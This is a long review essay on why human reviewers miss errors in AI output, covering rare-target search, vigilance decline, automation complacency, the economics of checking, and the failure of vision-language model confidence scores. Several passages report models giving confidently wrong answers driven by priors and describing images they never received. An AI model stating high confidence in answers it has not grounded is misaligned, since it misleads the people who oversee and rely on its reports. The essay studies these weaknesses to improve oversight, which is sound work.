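In *Great expectations* (2021), Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff shortened people's searches with a single sentence. They told one group, correctly, that each display had one or two targets. They told another that it had up to two, which wrongly suggested that some had none. The second group gave up sooner, found fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms. The difference lasted throughout the experiment because nobody told participants what they had missed. But quitting early can't explain every case. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the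 low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the effect in moving displays to the activation threshold.

Some misses happen out of habit. A person who has answered "absent" fifty times in a row may do so again before thinking, and can often catch the mistake if the experimenter allows a correction. A reviewer who habitually approves an AI agent's requests could make similar mistakes.

Feedback also affects how far people shift. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion rose more in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them that targets were rare. In one set of experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells, neither novices nor experts shifted reliably without feedback. Reviewers of AI output seldom learn which errors they missed, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how far they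 shift. But the radiologists who missed 30% of the added cancers also had little feedback, so a lack of feedback doesn't necessarily prevent the shift.

People may miss rare targets because searching for them is boring and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding prevalence barely improved their predictions. The researchers conclude that mind wandering explains most of the prevalence effect, but they expect rarity to have some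 direct influence.

Their evidence that rarity causes mind wandering is weaker than the title suggests. People can't know in advance whether a display has a target, so if rarity makes their minds wander, they should report it about equally after displays with and without one. But the group with rare targets reported clearly more mind wandering only after displays with a target. Finding a target may have led people to say that they had been concentrating, so some of the reported wandering may have been a result of missing the target. Participants also received no feedback, which would tend to shrink the direct effect of rarity.

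### From radar screens to the vigilance decrement

The longer people keep watch for occasional signals, the worse they get at detecting them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Research on it began in 1943, when the British commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

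Klein and Feltmate add that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention did not.

Researchers have argued for sixty years over whether people who keep watch lose sensitivity over time or become stricter about what they report. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a fairly large average loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in many modern vigilance tasks raise almost no false alarms. When these people become stricter, their catch rate falls but their false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall, so the formula for sensitivity shows a loss that may not have happened. Lapses, in which people look away or think about something else, complicate the measurement further. Some recent studies that estimate lapses separately find that lapses and a stricter criterion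 explain the decline in performance without any clear loss of sensitivity.

Researchers also disagree about why performance declines. According to the resource-depletion account, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than people can restore it. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, and evidence that lack of sleep makes the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes other experiments in which performance fell more when the task also loaded working memory.

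According to the underload account, the work is too dull to keep people's attention. Its supporters point out that people report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and that making a task more varied or engaging can improve performance.

The resource-control account is a compromise. It holds that mental capacity stays constant but people gradually lose control over how they use it, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. One study found a decline under both low and high mental load but not under moderate load, although later studies have not always replicated this. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will account for all the evidence.

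The classic experiments may not apply to someone reading AI reports. Mackworth's double jumps were over in a moment, but a report stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Broadbent reviewed the early research and concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a mammography study in which readers' sensitivity did not fall over time, and work showing that people do better when they control the pace. Someone supervising a robot or a fast-moving software agent is more like the radar operators.

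### When the machine performs steadily

A reviewer can also become less watchful because the machine's performance never seems to change. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people in a flight simulator to do two tasks by hand and to catch any engine faults that an automated monitoring system missed. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of these faults than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People did not have this problem when monitoring was their only task, so simple tiredness is a poor explanation.

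How reliable the automation is can matter, as well as how steady that reliability is. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the monitoring by hand. It's not clear that mind wandering explains the missed failures. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), a study of 16 people supervising an automated system, found that mind wandering did not depend on the system's reliability, though a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

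Reviewers are often tired when they check the output of a steadily reliable system. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the end of a shift among the conditions in which clinicians are least likely to catch a generally reliable system's errors.

### The effort of checking code

Checking AI output may itself tire people. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of an experiment by Fan, Liu and colleagues, reports that 60 people did three Python programming tasks with and without an AI assistant. The assistant used the same model in three interfaces: suggestions in the code, a chat window, and a structured form for requests. It reduced participants' workload and helped them work faster and write correct programs more often.

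Fan and colleagues also built an index of "verification load" from how often the code failed, how long participants took to first compile it, how much they rewrote, and how often they paused or switched between activities. This load partly accounted for the rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next. The index is an indirect measure, because a programmer might also pause or rewrite code when the problem is hard. The experiment links checking to fatigue, but it doesn't show that tired programmers miss more of the AI's errors.

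AI help may not reduce the workload when the task is to understand code rather than write it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that an assistant increased the workload for both small and large programs, and for programmers at every level of experience. The paper attributes this to programmers still having to understand the code themselves while also comparing the assistant's account with their own. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they had to go through results "line by line" because they were accountable for them.

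### Why expectation-matching errors should suffer most

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of odd errors and 30% of expectation-matching ones, and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. Errors then become rarer, and the reviewer becomes strict enough to flag only 1% of correct outputs. If their ability to tell errors from correct outputs stays the same, the catch rate falls to about 59% for odd errors and 6% for expectation-matching ones. The reviewer now misses about a third of the odd errors they used to catch and four-fifths of the expectation-matching ones. The drop in percentage points is larger for odd errors (31 against 24) because the reviewer caught few expectation-matching errors to begin with.

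Quitting early should add to the imbalance. Cox and colleagues predicted that people who quit early would mainly miss the targets that are hard to spot, since they tend to find those last. A reviewer who finds only odd errors may then conclude that the system makes no other kind, and search even less thoroughly for errors that look normal.

If a tired reviewer pays no attention to one output in five, the catch rate falls from 30% to 24% for expectation-matching errors and from 90% to 72% for other errors, a drop of one-fifth in both cases. Fatigue reduces the catch rate proportionally more for expectation-matching errors only if it also makes the reviewer less thorough on the remaining outputs or stricter about what counts as an error. Hemmerich and colleagues do report steeper declines over time for targets that are harder to notice.

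That evidence is about how visible a target is. Neither Cox and colleagues nor the experiments Hemmerich and colleagues reviewed compared errors that matched people's expectations with errors that surprised them. An experiment that used patients' histories to change what reviewers expected would also have to vary how often the AI was wrong and how long the reviewers had been working.

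## Whether checking typical outputs less is a reasonable use of effort

A reviewer may only glance at typical-looking outputs to save effort for those that look wrong, rather than because they are tired or biased. The argument for this habit is that reviewers don't have time to check everything closely, so they should spend their time on odd outputs, which are wrong more often than typical ones.

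Even if both premises are true, they only show that a reviewer should check odd outputs first. Whether typical outputs also deserve a check depends on how often they are wrong.

### What a check is worth

A check pays for itself when

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that an output is wrong, given how it looks, and c is the chance that a check would find the error (not the criterion of signal detection theory). L is the loss if the error gets through, and k is the cost of the check. The table uses invented figures, with a loss of $1,000 and a cost of $10 per check.

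| Output | p | c | Value of a check | Worth $10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, from a more reliable system | 1% | 0.5 | $5 | No |
| Typical, from a less reliable system | 4% | 0.5 | $20 | Yes |
| Odd | 20% | 0.9 | $180 | Yes |

For typical outputs, the break-even error rate is 2%.

Suppose the less reliable system produces 950 typical outputs and 50 odd ones. Checking every odd output costs $500 and catches 9 of the 10 errors, or about $56 per error caught. Checking every typical output costs $9,500 and catches 19 of the 38 errors, or $500 per error caught. A reviewer with time for only 50 checks should spend them all on odd outputs. But each missed error costs $1,000, so checking the typical outputs too would still save more money than it costs.

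Reviewers also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes of someone's time later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong, and above that rate the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. By this formula, a reviewer should spend about 8 minutes on a typical output with a 4% chance of error and about 16 minutes on an odd one with a 20% chance, so the odd output gets only twice the time though it is five times as likely to be wrong.

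### The case for selective checking

Engineers worked on this problem long before anyone reviewed AI output. People monitoring several instruments can look at only one at a time, so they have to divide their looks among them. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) proposed in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* that the time until the next look at an instrument depends on its last reading. For example, a pilot could leave a gauge alone for longer if it was last well within its limits. By this standard, someone who seldom looks at a steady gauge may be doing the job well, even though they will occasionally miss something.

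Moray and Inagaki applied the same reasoning to complacency in 2000. Before calling someone complacent, an investigator has to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked, because even an ideal monitor misses some signals. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they object that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a poorly designed system.

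*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates such an ideal for a flight simulator and compares it with data from earlier research. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, by the model's measure, but became more efficient over time. According to the paper, this improvement is inconsistent with complacency. It is only a partial defence, because they may still have fallen short of the ideal.

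People can also check too often. When Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly varying signal, participants avoided long prediction intervals even when a long interval was best.

Rational inattention, an economic theory developed by Christopher Sims, holds that people may do best to ignore some information, even when it is freely available, because processing it takes effort. But people who take in less information rely more on what they already believe. If a reviewer follows the theory, the errors they miss should mostly be ones that match their expectations. The theory explains why reviewers miss these errors, but the errors are still just as harmful.

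*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that people weigh the effort of checking AI against the benefit. In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about a fifth of the time. The researchers measured how many of its wrong suggestions people accepted.

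When the AI gave only an answer, people accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which were easier to check. Drawing the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but people accepted fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve unaided. Writing the route out as a list of turns helped less than drawing it. In one version, the route turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

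In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of these mazes, so perfect checking would have earned people at most about 12 cents more per maze at the high rate and a quarter of a cent more at the low rate, which is too little to get most people to solve a 50-by-50 maze.

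Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice and not an inevitable result of how people think. Their results show that people adjust their checking to how much effort it takes and how much they gain from it, but not that they check the right amount. The participants had practised with immediate feedback, so they had some idea of how often the AI was wrong. They could also see when a route was wrong, because it crossed a wall. Reviewers of medical reports or code often have neither advantage.

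### When a typical answer carries little information

A typical appearance is good evidence that an output is correct only if the system would have produced something different had the facts been different. Suppose 40 of 1,000 chest films show a pneumothorax, and catching a missed one is worth $500. One AI system reports 36 of them and calls the other 964 films normal. Only 4 of those 964 normal reports are wrong, about 0.4%, so checking one is worth about $2. Another system calls every film normal because most films are. Its normal reports are wrong 4% of the time, so checking one is worth $20.

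The two systems' normal reports could be identical, so a radiologist can't tell from the report alone whether to skip the check. The second system is plausible, since two of the models that Kale and Bajwa tested missed all 432 pneumothoraces. The comparison with gauges is also limited, because a working gauge responds to the engine, whereas a model that answers from its prior may write "normal" whatever the film shows.

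Defenders of selective checking can reply that reviewers should estimate p separately for each system and kind of case, not from appearance alone. That would solve the problem if reviewers had the data to make those estimates.

Errors that look typical may also be harder to find with an ordinary check, which would lower c. In a study reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants who checked the step-by-step record of an AI agent's work missed small errors with large effects. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, points out that a human check is limited by the layer of the work that the person can see.

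This rule has the awkward result that the worse a check is at finding errors, the easier it is to justify skipping it. If a check finds only 20% of the errors in typical outputs, then at a 4% error rate it is worth $8, and the reviewer should skip it. But suppose a more thorough check costs $25 and finds 90% of the errors. It is worth $36, which leaves a gain of $11. A reviewer should therefore apply the rule to the best check available, not just the one they are used to. For many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, that would have meant replacing generic checks with one well-chosen test.

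### Missed errors give no feedback

Most reviewers can estimate p only from the errors they notice. Suppose 3% of typical outputs are wrong and a check finds half of these errors. A reviewer who checks every typical output will find errors in 1.5% of them. If they take that as the true error rate, they will value a check at $7.50 instead of the $15 it is worth, and stop checking. With the other figures unchanged, they would make the same mistake at any true error rate between 2% and 4%.

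Once a reviewer stops checking typical outputs, they no longer see the errors in them, so an estimate of the error rate that is too low stays too low unless someone later reports the damage. Bad luck can also lead a reviewer to stop. If 4% of typical outputs contain errors, a reviewer who checks 50 has about a 13% chance of finding none. Reviewers can more easily correct their estimates for odd outputs because they keep checking those.

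People may even treat a lucky escape as evidence of safety. Innes-Jones, in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, describes research by Dillon and Tinsley in which managers who had experienced a near miss saw the hazard as less likely and made riskier decisions. Aerossurance gives an example from a British railway in 2015, where a maintenance team had walked back without incident along a line open to trains, assumed they could do it again after lunch, and had a near miss. A reviewer who approves a wrong report and hears nothing more has even less reason to worry, because they don't know there was a near miss.

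The defenders' best reply is that the rule leaves out a benefit of checking. Checks also show the reviewer how common errors are, so some are worthwhile even if the errors they catch don't justify the effort. Lijo calculates how many outputs a reviewer would have to check, without finding a single error, to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worth the effort. The number is roughly 3 divided by the break-even rate, which comes to 352 in the example with a rate of 0.85% and 149 for a rate of 2%. The checks have to be thorough. If they found only half of the errors, the reviewer would need about twice as many.

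A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should also prefer to overestimate it. In Lijo's example, underestimating the rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per output, counting the later damage, as long as the true rate is above about 8.5%. Overestimating it tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

Lijo tested how such a mistaken belief affected an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against companies' financial filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed wrong figures in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Human reviewers, who weren't tested, might respond less sharply to a stated error rate.

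### Who pays for a missed error

In many jobs, reviewers spend their own time looking for errors that would harm someone else. Suppose a missed error costs a hospital and its patients $1,000 but costs the reviewer only $100, through embarrassment or extra work. For the reviewer, checking a typical output with a 4% chance of error is worth $2, and checking an odd one is worth $18. If each check takes $10 worth of effort, the reviewer will check only the odd outputs, although the hospital would want both checked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about programmers, for whom shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

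Better AI can make this harder to fix. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which shows that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. The rule may explain why. Suppose the hospital penalises reviewers for each error they miss. At a 4% error rate, the penalty has to exceed $500 before a $10 check is worth the reviewer's effort. If the error rate falls to 2%, the penalty has to exceed $1,000.

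Reviewers may also check too little because they have too much other work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a version of the rule for a team with a queue of tasks, where each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. As the queue gets busier, each minute of checking causes more delay, and the best policy is to let riskier drafts through. In one of their simulations, the reviewer initially checked any draft with at least an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts became more common, the extra work made the queue busier, and the reviewer then checked only drafts with at least a 33% chance of error.

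Within the model, checking typical outputs less is a sensible response to a shortage of time, which supports Moray and Inagaki's point about system design. The reviewer may be using the available hours as well as possible while the organisation provides too few.

### One fault repeated across many outputs

The rule also treats each output separately, although a single fault in an AI system can produce the same error repeatedly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a fault that makes one typical output in ten wrong, and that it otherwise makes no errors of this kind. The average error rate is 1%, so each check is worth $5, and a reviewer who follows the rule skips every check.

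Yet checking 30 of the next 1,000 outputs would cost only $300. If the fault exists, those checks have a 79% chance of exposing it. The hospital could then correct the other 970 outputs, about 97 of which would be wrong, and avoid losses of about $97,000. Since there is only a 10% chance that the fault exists, the expected saving from the 30 checks is about $7,600. This assumes that the hospital would recognise the pattern from one error, and that correcting the remaining outputs would cost little.

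If the 30 checks find nothing, the chance that the fault exists drops from 10% to about 2%, and the reviewer has a better reason to relax. So defenders can accept the point about repeated faults without agreeing that reviewers should check everything. A reviewer can reasonably give typical outputs less attention than odd ones, but not checking typical ones at all is much harder to justify unless someone else has measured how often they are wrong.

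### How to recognise a reviewer who checks too little

A missed error doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is checking too little. If 1% of typical outputs are wrong, a reviewer who skips 1,000 of them misses about 10 errors but is still right to skip them under the rule.

The reviewer is checking too little if the error rate among the outputs they passed without checking is above the break-even point, which is 2% with the figures in the table. Suppose a second person thoroughly checks a random 500 of those outputs and finds 20 errors. If the true rate were 2% or lower, the chance of finding at least 20 would be less than 1 in 200, so the reviewer is almost certainly checking too little.

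The break-even point depends on what share of these errors the reviewer's checks catch. If the checks catch only 20%, the break-even point rises to 5%, and the same 20 errors would mean that the reviewer needs a better check rather than more of the same checks.

Lijo's model provides another test for reviewers who look at every output but spend longer on some. If errors are equally quick to find and equally harmful to miss, a reviewer who divides their time well leaves the same error rate in every group of outputs they check. If the remaining error rate is higher among typical outputs than among odd ones, the reviewer should move some time from the odd outputs to the typical ones.

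Neither test shows why the reviewer checks too little. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the AI handled badly. Consultants with AI finished faster than those without, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged correctly that mistakes in an experiment would matter little to them. The published data fit both explanations. An experimenter could test them by telling some consultants how often the AI fails on such tasks and giving others more to lose from mistakes. If the warning alone made people check more, the problem was probably a mistaken belief about the AI, whereas if only the higher stakes did, the consultants probably had too little to lose.

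## Why confidence scores do not flag these errors

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer, but the scores often fail to flag prior-driven errors, because the prior that produces the wrong answer also produces the high score. If wrong answers got lower scores, reviewers could use the scores to choose which normal reports to check. The reports themselves do not show which few need it.

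### Three ways to get a score

A vision-language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and what it has written so far. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the chosen answer. For a yes-or-no question, that is the larger of the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

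Suppose a model has learned that 96% of chest films show no pneumothorax, so it starts with odds of 24 to 1 against one. A film then shows a line that is 200 times as likely with a pneumothorax as without. If the model gave the line its full weight, the odds would become about 8 to 1 in favour of a pneumothorax. If it underweights the line and shifts the odds by a factor of only 2, they remain 12 to 1 against, and the model gives the wrong answer with 92% confidence. The confidence score reflects only the final odds, so it doesn't show whether they came mainly from the film or from the 96% base rate.

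Developers can also run the model many times with some randomness and count how often it gives the same answer. Each run draws on the same probabilities, so this model would answer "no" in about 92 of 100 runs. Repeated sampling can expose errors that vary from run to run, such as an invented date, but it reproduces errors that come from a stable prior.

The remaining method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) explains that researchers often have no alternative with commercial models because they cannot access the token probabilities. But the model writes its confidence rating as it writes any other text, and nothing forces the rating to depend on the image. It may not even depend on the model's own reasoning. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers varied parts of the reasoning that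 one model had written before rating its confidence. The model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed in about 64–73% of cases. After training intended to improve the ratings, it barely changed in 70–79% of cases.

### Familiar objects with a part added

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked five models to count the legs or stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17% on the altered pictures, and 2% on those of animals. About 76% of their answers on the altered pictures would have been right for the ordinary version.

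Vo and colleagues ran two of the models five times on the altered pictures and also asked them how confident they were.

| | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| Questions with at least one right answer in five runs | 30.2% | 22.9% |
| Share of runs that gave the most common answer | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 84.7% | 97.8% |

Agreement and stated confidence were both high while accuracy was below 20%. Asking the five models to double-check their answers raised their average accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points.

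Newer models still make these errors. GPT-5 scored 31% on the same pictures. On the altered animals alone, *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports scores of 4.6% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 new pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. In 77% of all errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual count.

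Alzahrani and colleagues ran most of these tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models added 3.8 points on average, and warning the models that some images were altered added 4.3. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. The study also didn't measure confidence, so it shows that prior-driven errors persist but not how confident the newer models are when they make them.

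### A calibrated score that finds no errors

High confidence looks more reasonable across an ordinary mix of pictures, where oddities like five-legged pumas are rare. Suppose that only one picture in ten were altered, and that the two models in the table were as confident about the unaltered pictures as about the altered ones. They would answer correctly about 92% of the time, close to their average stated confidence of 91%.

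The score would then be calibrated, meaning it matches the average success rate. Discrimination is a separate property, which is whether the score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 95% confidence.

| | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical images | 900 | 895 | 5 |
| Atypical images | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

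The score is perfectly calibrated, since 950 of the 1,000 answers are right, but it can't help a reviewer decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer. A random sample of 100 answers will contain about 5 errors, whereas the 100 answers about atypical images contain 45. Scores of 99% for typical images and 55% for atypical ones would be just as well calibrated overall and would lead the reviewer to most of the errors.

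Ordinary training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the right answer, which can produce a confidence score that is calibrated but doesn't discriminate. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model can do nearly as well as possible in training while ignoring the image, if the image adds little to what the question already reveals. If 96% of films show no pneumothorax, a model that answers "no pneumothorax" with 96% confidence for every film has an average training penalty of 0.17 (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer). A model that gives both answers 50% has a penalty of 0.69, and a perfect model has none. The first model therefore avoids three-quarters of the second model's penalty without using the films. It is also perfectly calibrated, although it misses every pneumothorax.

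Across the ten subject areas in that paper, giving models the image raised their accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that doesn't discriminate and 1 for a perfect one. Lowering every 95% to 80% can correct overconfidence, but it leaves the answers ranked in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

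On some tasks, confidence scores distinguish correct answers from errors well. *CLOSE* (2026) describes asking models whether each object they had mentioned in a photo caption was in the photo. The probability they gave to "yes" separated real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. A low score can therefore be a good reason to check an answer, although a high score is still weak grounds for skipping the check.

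### Medical answers without the right image

In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in its medical answers depends on the patient's image. They gave seven models yes-or-no questions from three medical test sets, then repeated the questions with no image, a black image, or an unrelated medical image.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average confidence | Same answer as with the right image |
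|---|---|---|---|
| Right image | 76.2% | 87.1% | |
| No image | 54.4% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Unrelated medical image | 56.0% | 90.1% | 61.9% |

The models were most confident when they had the wrong image. Wu and colleagues also emphasise a weaker piece of evidence, which is that around 60% of the answers stayed the same. Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers with these proportions of "yes" would agree about half the time, so this is only modestly above chance. The right image changed many answers and raised accuracy by more than 20 points.

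Larger models also answer without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images without attaching them. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing chest films, skin photographs and other medical images, it named diseases far more often than it called the image normal. If an upload fails, a hospital could get a confident description of a film that the model never received.

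Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test. It outscored radiologists by more than 10% without seeing any X-rays. This shows how well a model can infer answers from the wording of the questions, but the researchers are careful not to claim that models never use images.

In a manual review of 1,000 answers, *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that most of the confident errors came from misread or invented visual details. In a smaller share, the model's prior expectations had overridden the image.

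### The gorilla scan as a test for models

In *Looked but didn't see*, Raymond, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave AI models still frames and videos of lung scans. Some scans contained a gorilla, like the scan in which most radiologists had missed one, and control scans did not. Models could find the gorilla in both formats, but some missed it, depending on the model's generation and the type of image. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than most. The paper calls the misses inattentional blindness, a term that describes the models' behaviour but doesn't show that the cause is the same as in people.

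Some systems also reported gorillas that were not there. BiomedParse, which outlines whatever structure the user names, marked a "gorilla" in 82% of the frames in videos without one. If it also marked one in 90% of the frames that had a gorilla, it would seem excellent at finding them, but its sensitivity (d′) would be only about 0.37. Raymond and colleagues conclude that nobody can claim a model saw something without measuring its false alarms on matched images.

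BiomedParse's result shows that a request can prompt a false finding, though it is not direct evidence about confidence scores because BiomedParse produces outlines rather than written answers. A radiologist who asks a model "Is there a pneumothorax?" may be pushing it towards "yes", even if its training makes "no" more likely.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

Wu and colleagues found that the most obvious fix, removing the image to see whether the answer changes, barely works for individual answers (AUROC 0.54, where 0.5 is chance).

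Checking whether a model's answer changes when the film is removed does not pick out individual errors, because the usual answer is usually right. A model should report no pneumothorax on a healthy chest, and it may well give the same answer without the film. If a model answers "no" for all 1,000 films, 40 of which show a pneumothorax, removing the film changes none of its answers. The test then shows that the model ignores the films, but it cannot separate the 40 wrong answers from the 960 right ones.

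Wu and colleagues got better results by repeating each question without the image and with black, noisy and blurred versions, then measuring how much the probabilities of the original answer and its opposite changed. A simple statistical model, trained on questions with known answers, converted these changes into a risk score. The table compares this score with two that use only the original image. The last column gives the share of answers that a reviewer could accept unchecked if up to 10% of those accepted may be wrong.

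| Score | AUROC | Answers accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.555 | 14.2% |
| Model's rating of whether its answer is true | 0.616 | 31.2% |
| Comparison with missing and altered images | 0.736 | 49.6% |

The comparison also found errors that repeated sampling had missed because the answers agreed. Among answers that repeated sampling rated as safer than average, 31.8% of those the comparison rated as risky were wrong, compared with 11.1% of the rest. This is an improvement, but half of the answers would still need checking, and up to one in ten of those accepted could be wrong. The method also works only for yes-or-no questions, whereas an AI-drafted radiology report contains many free-text claims.

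Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, proposed a score for short written answers. It multiplies two quantities:

risk = σ × (1 + E)

Here σ is how much the model's confidence varies from token to token, and E is how much the image changes each token's log-probability on average. Across 16 combinations of models and tests, the score's average AUROC was 0.679, compared with 0.574 for a method based on repeated sampling. But σ alone reached 0.670, so including E added only 0.009.

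The formula is also poorly suited to prior-driven errors. If a model answers confidently from its prior, its confidence may vary little from token to token, and the image has little effect, so σ and E are both low and the answer gets a low risk score. The score is better at catching answers where the model is confident about some words and unsure about others.

Removing images may be more useful for testing a whole system before anyone relies on it. In *Mirage*, the researchers took three standard tests and discarded every question that any of three leading models had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining questions from a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the image was 15.4%, compared with 61.5% on the full test. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. The models had all answered these questions wrongly from the text alone, so the result suggests the images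 often failed to correct them, though these questions may also be harder. On a test of college-level subjects, the same filter lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy only from 76.0% to 67.1%. A hospital would therefore need to test a model on the kind of images it uses.

### Altering part of the image

In a more precise test, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used software to find the part of each image that the question was about, blurred only that part, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Unlike a heat map, this directly tests whether the answer depends on that part. In six models on three tests, the probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of the images. In some examples, three models all gave wrong answers with more than 99% confidence, and blurring made almost no difference.

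An answer that blurring barely affects may still be right, however. On questions about whether an object was present, one model got 89.5% right even among the fifth of images where blurring had the least effect. Plain token probability was the best score for finding errors in 10 of the 18 combinations of models and tests. In the other eight, the best score included blurring or the model's stated confidence, usually combined with other signals. Blurring the whole image worked best for one capable model on science questions, with an AUROC of 0.87, though from only 46 questions. For an older model on mathematics questions, the AUROC was 0.29, so wrong answers tended to look safer than right ones.

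It is hard to choose how strongly to alter a medical image. *When to Trust the Answer* (2025) points out that a strong change may destroy the signs of disease, while a model that relies on its prior may ignore a weak change. For example, a blur that hides a faint pneumothorax removes the evidence the model should have used.

Asking another model may not solve the problem. Zhang found that models from different families tended to ignore the same images, with an average rank correlation of 0.37. Checking an answer against the image can fail for a similar reason. *PROVE* (2026) argues that if a model has systematically misread a film, checks of consistency and of visual evidence both tend to reinforce the mistake.

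Altering the image can also improve the answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered pictures, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, presumably because the models recognised the familiar scene less easily. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted and gained only 4.3 points. Both methods require someone to know in advance which part of the image matters.

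### Probing the model's internal states

If a model registers the evidence but doesn't use it, its internal activity might provide a better confidence score. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, as Kale and Bajwa did with pneumothorax. Vo and colleagues trained one to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The probe was right 95% of the time using the output of a small model's image-processing stage, while the full model was right 50% of the time because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

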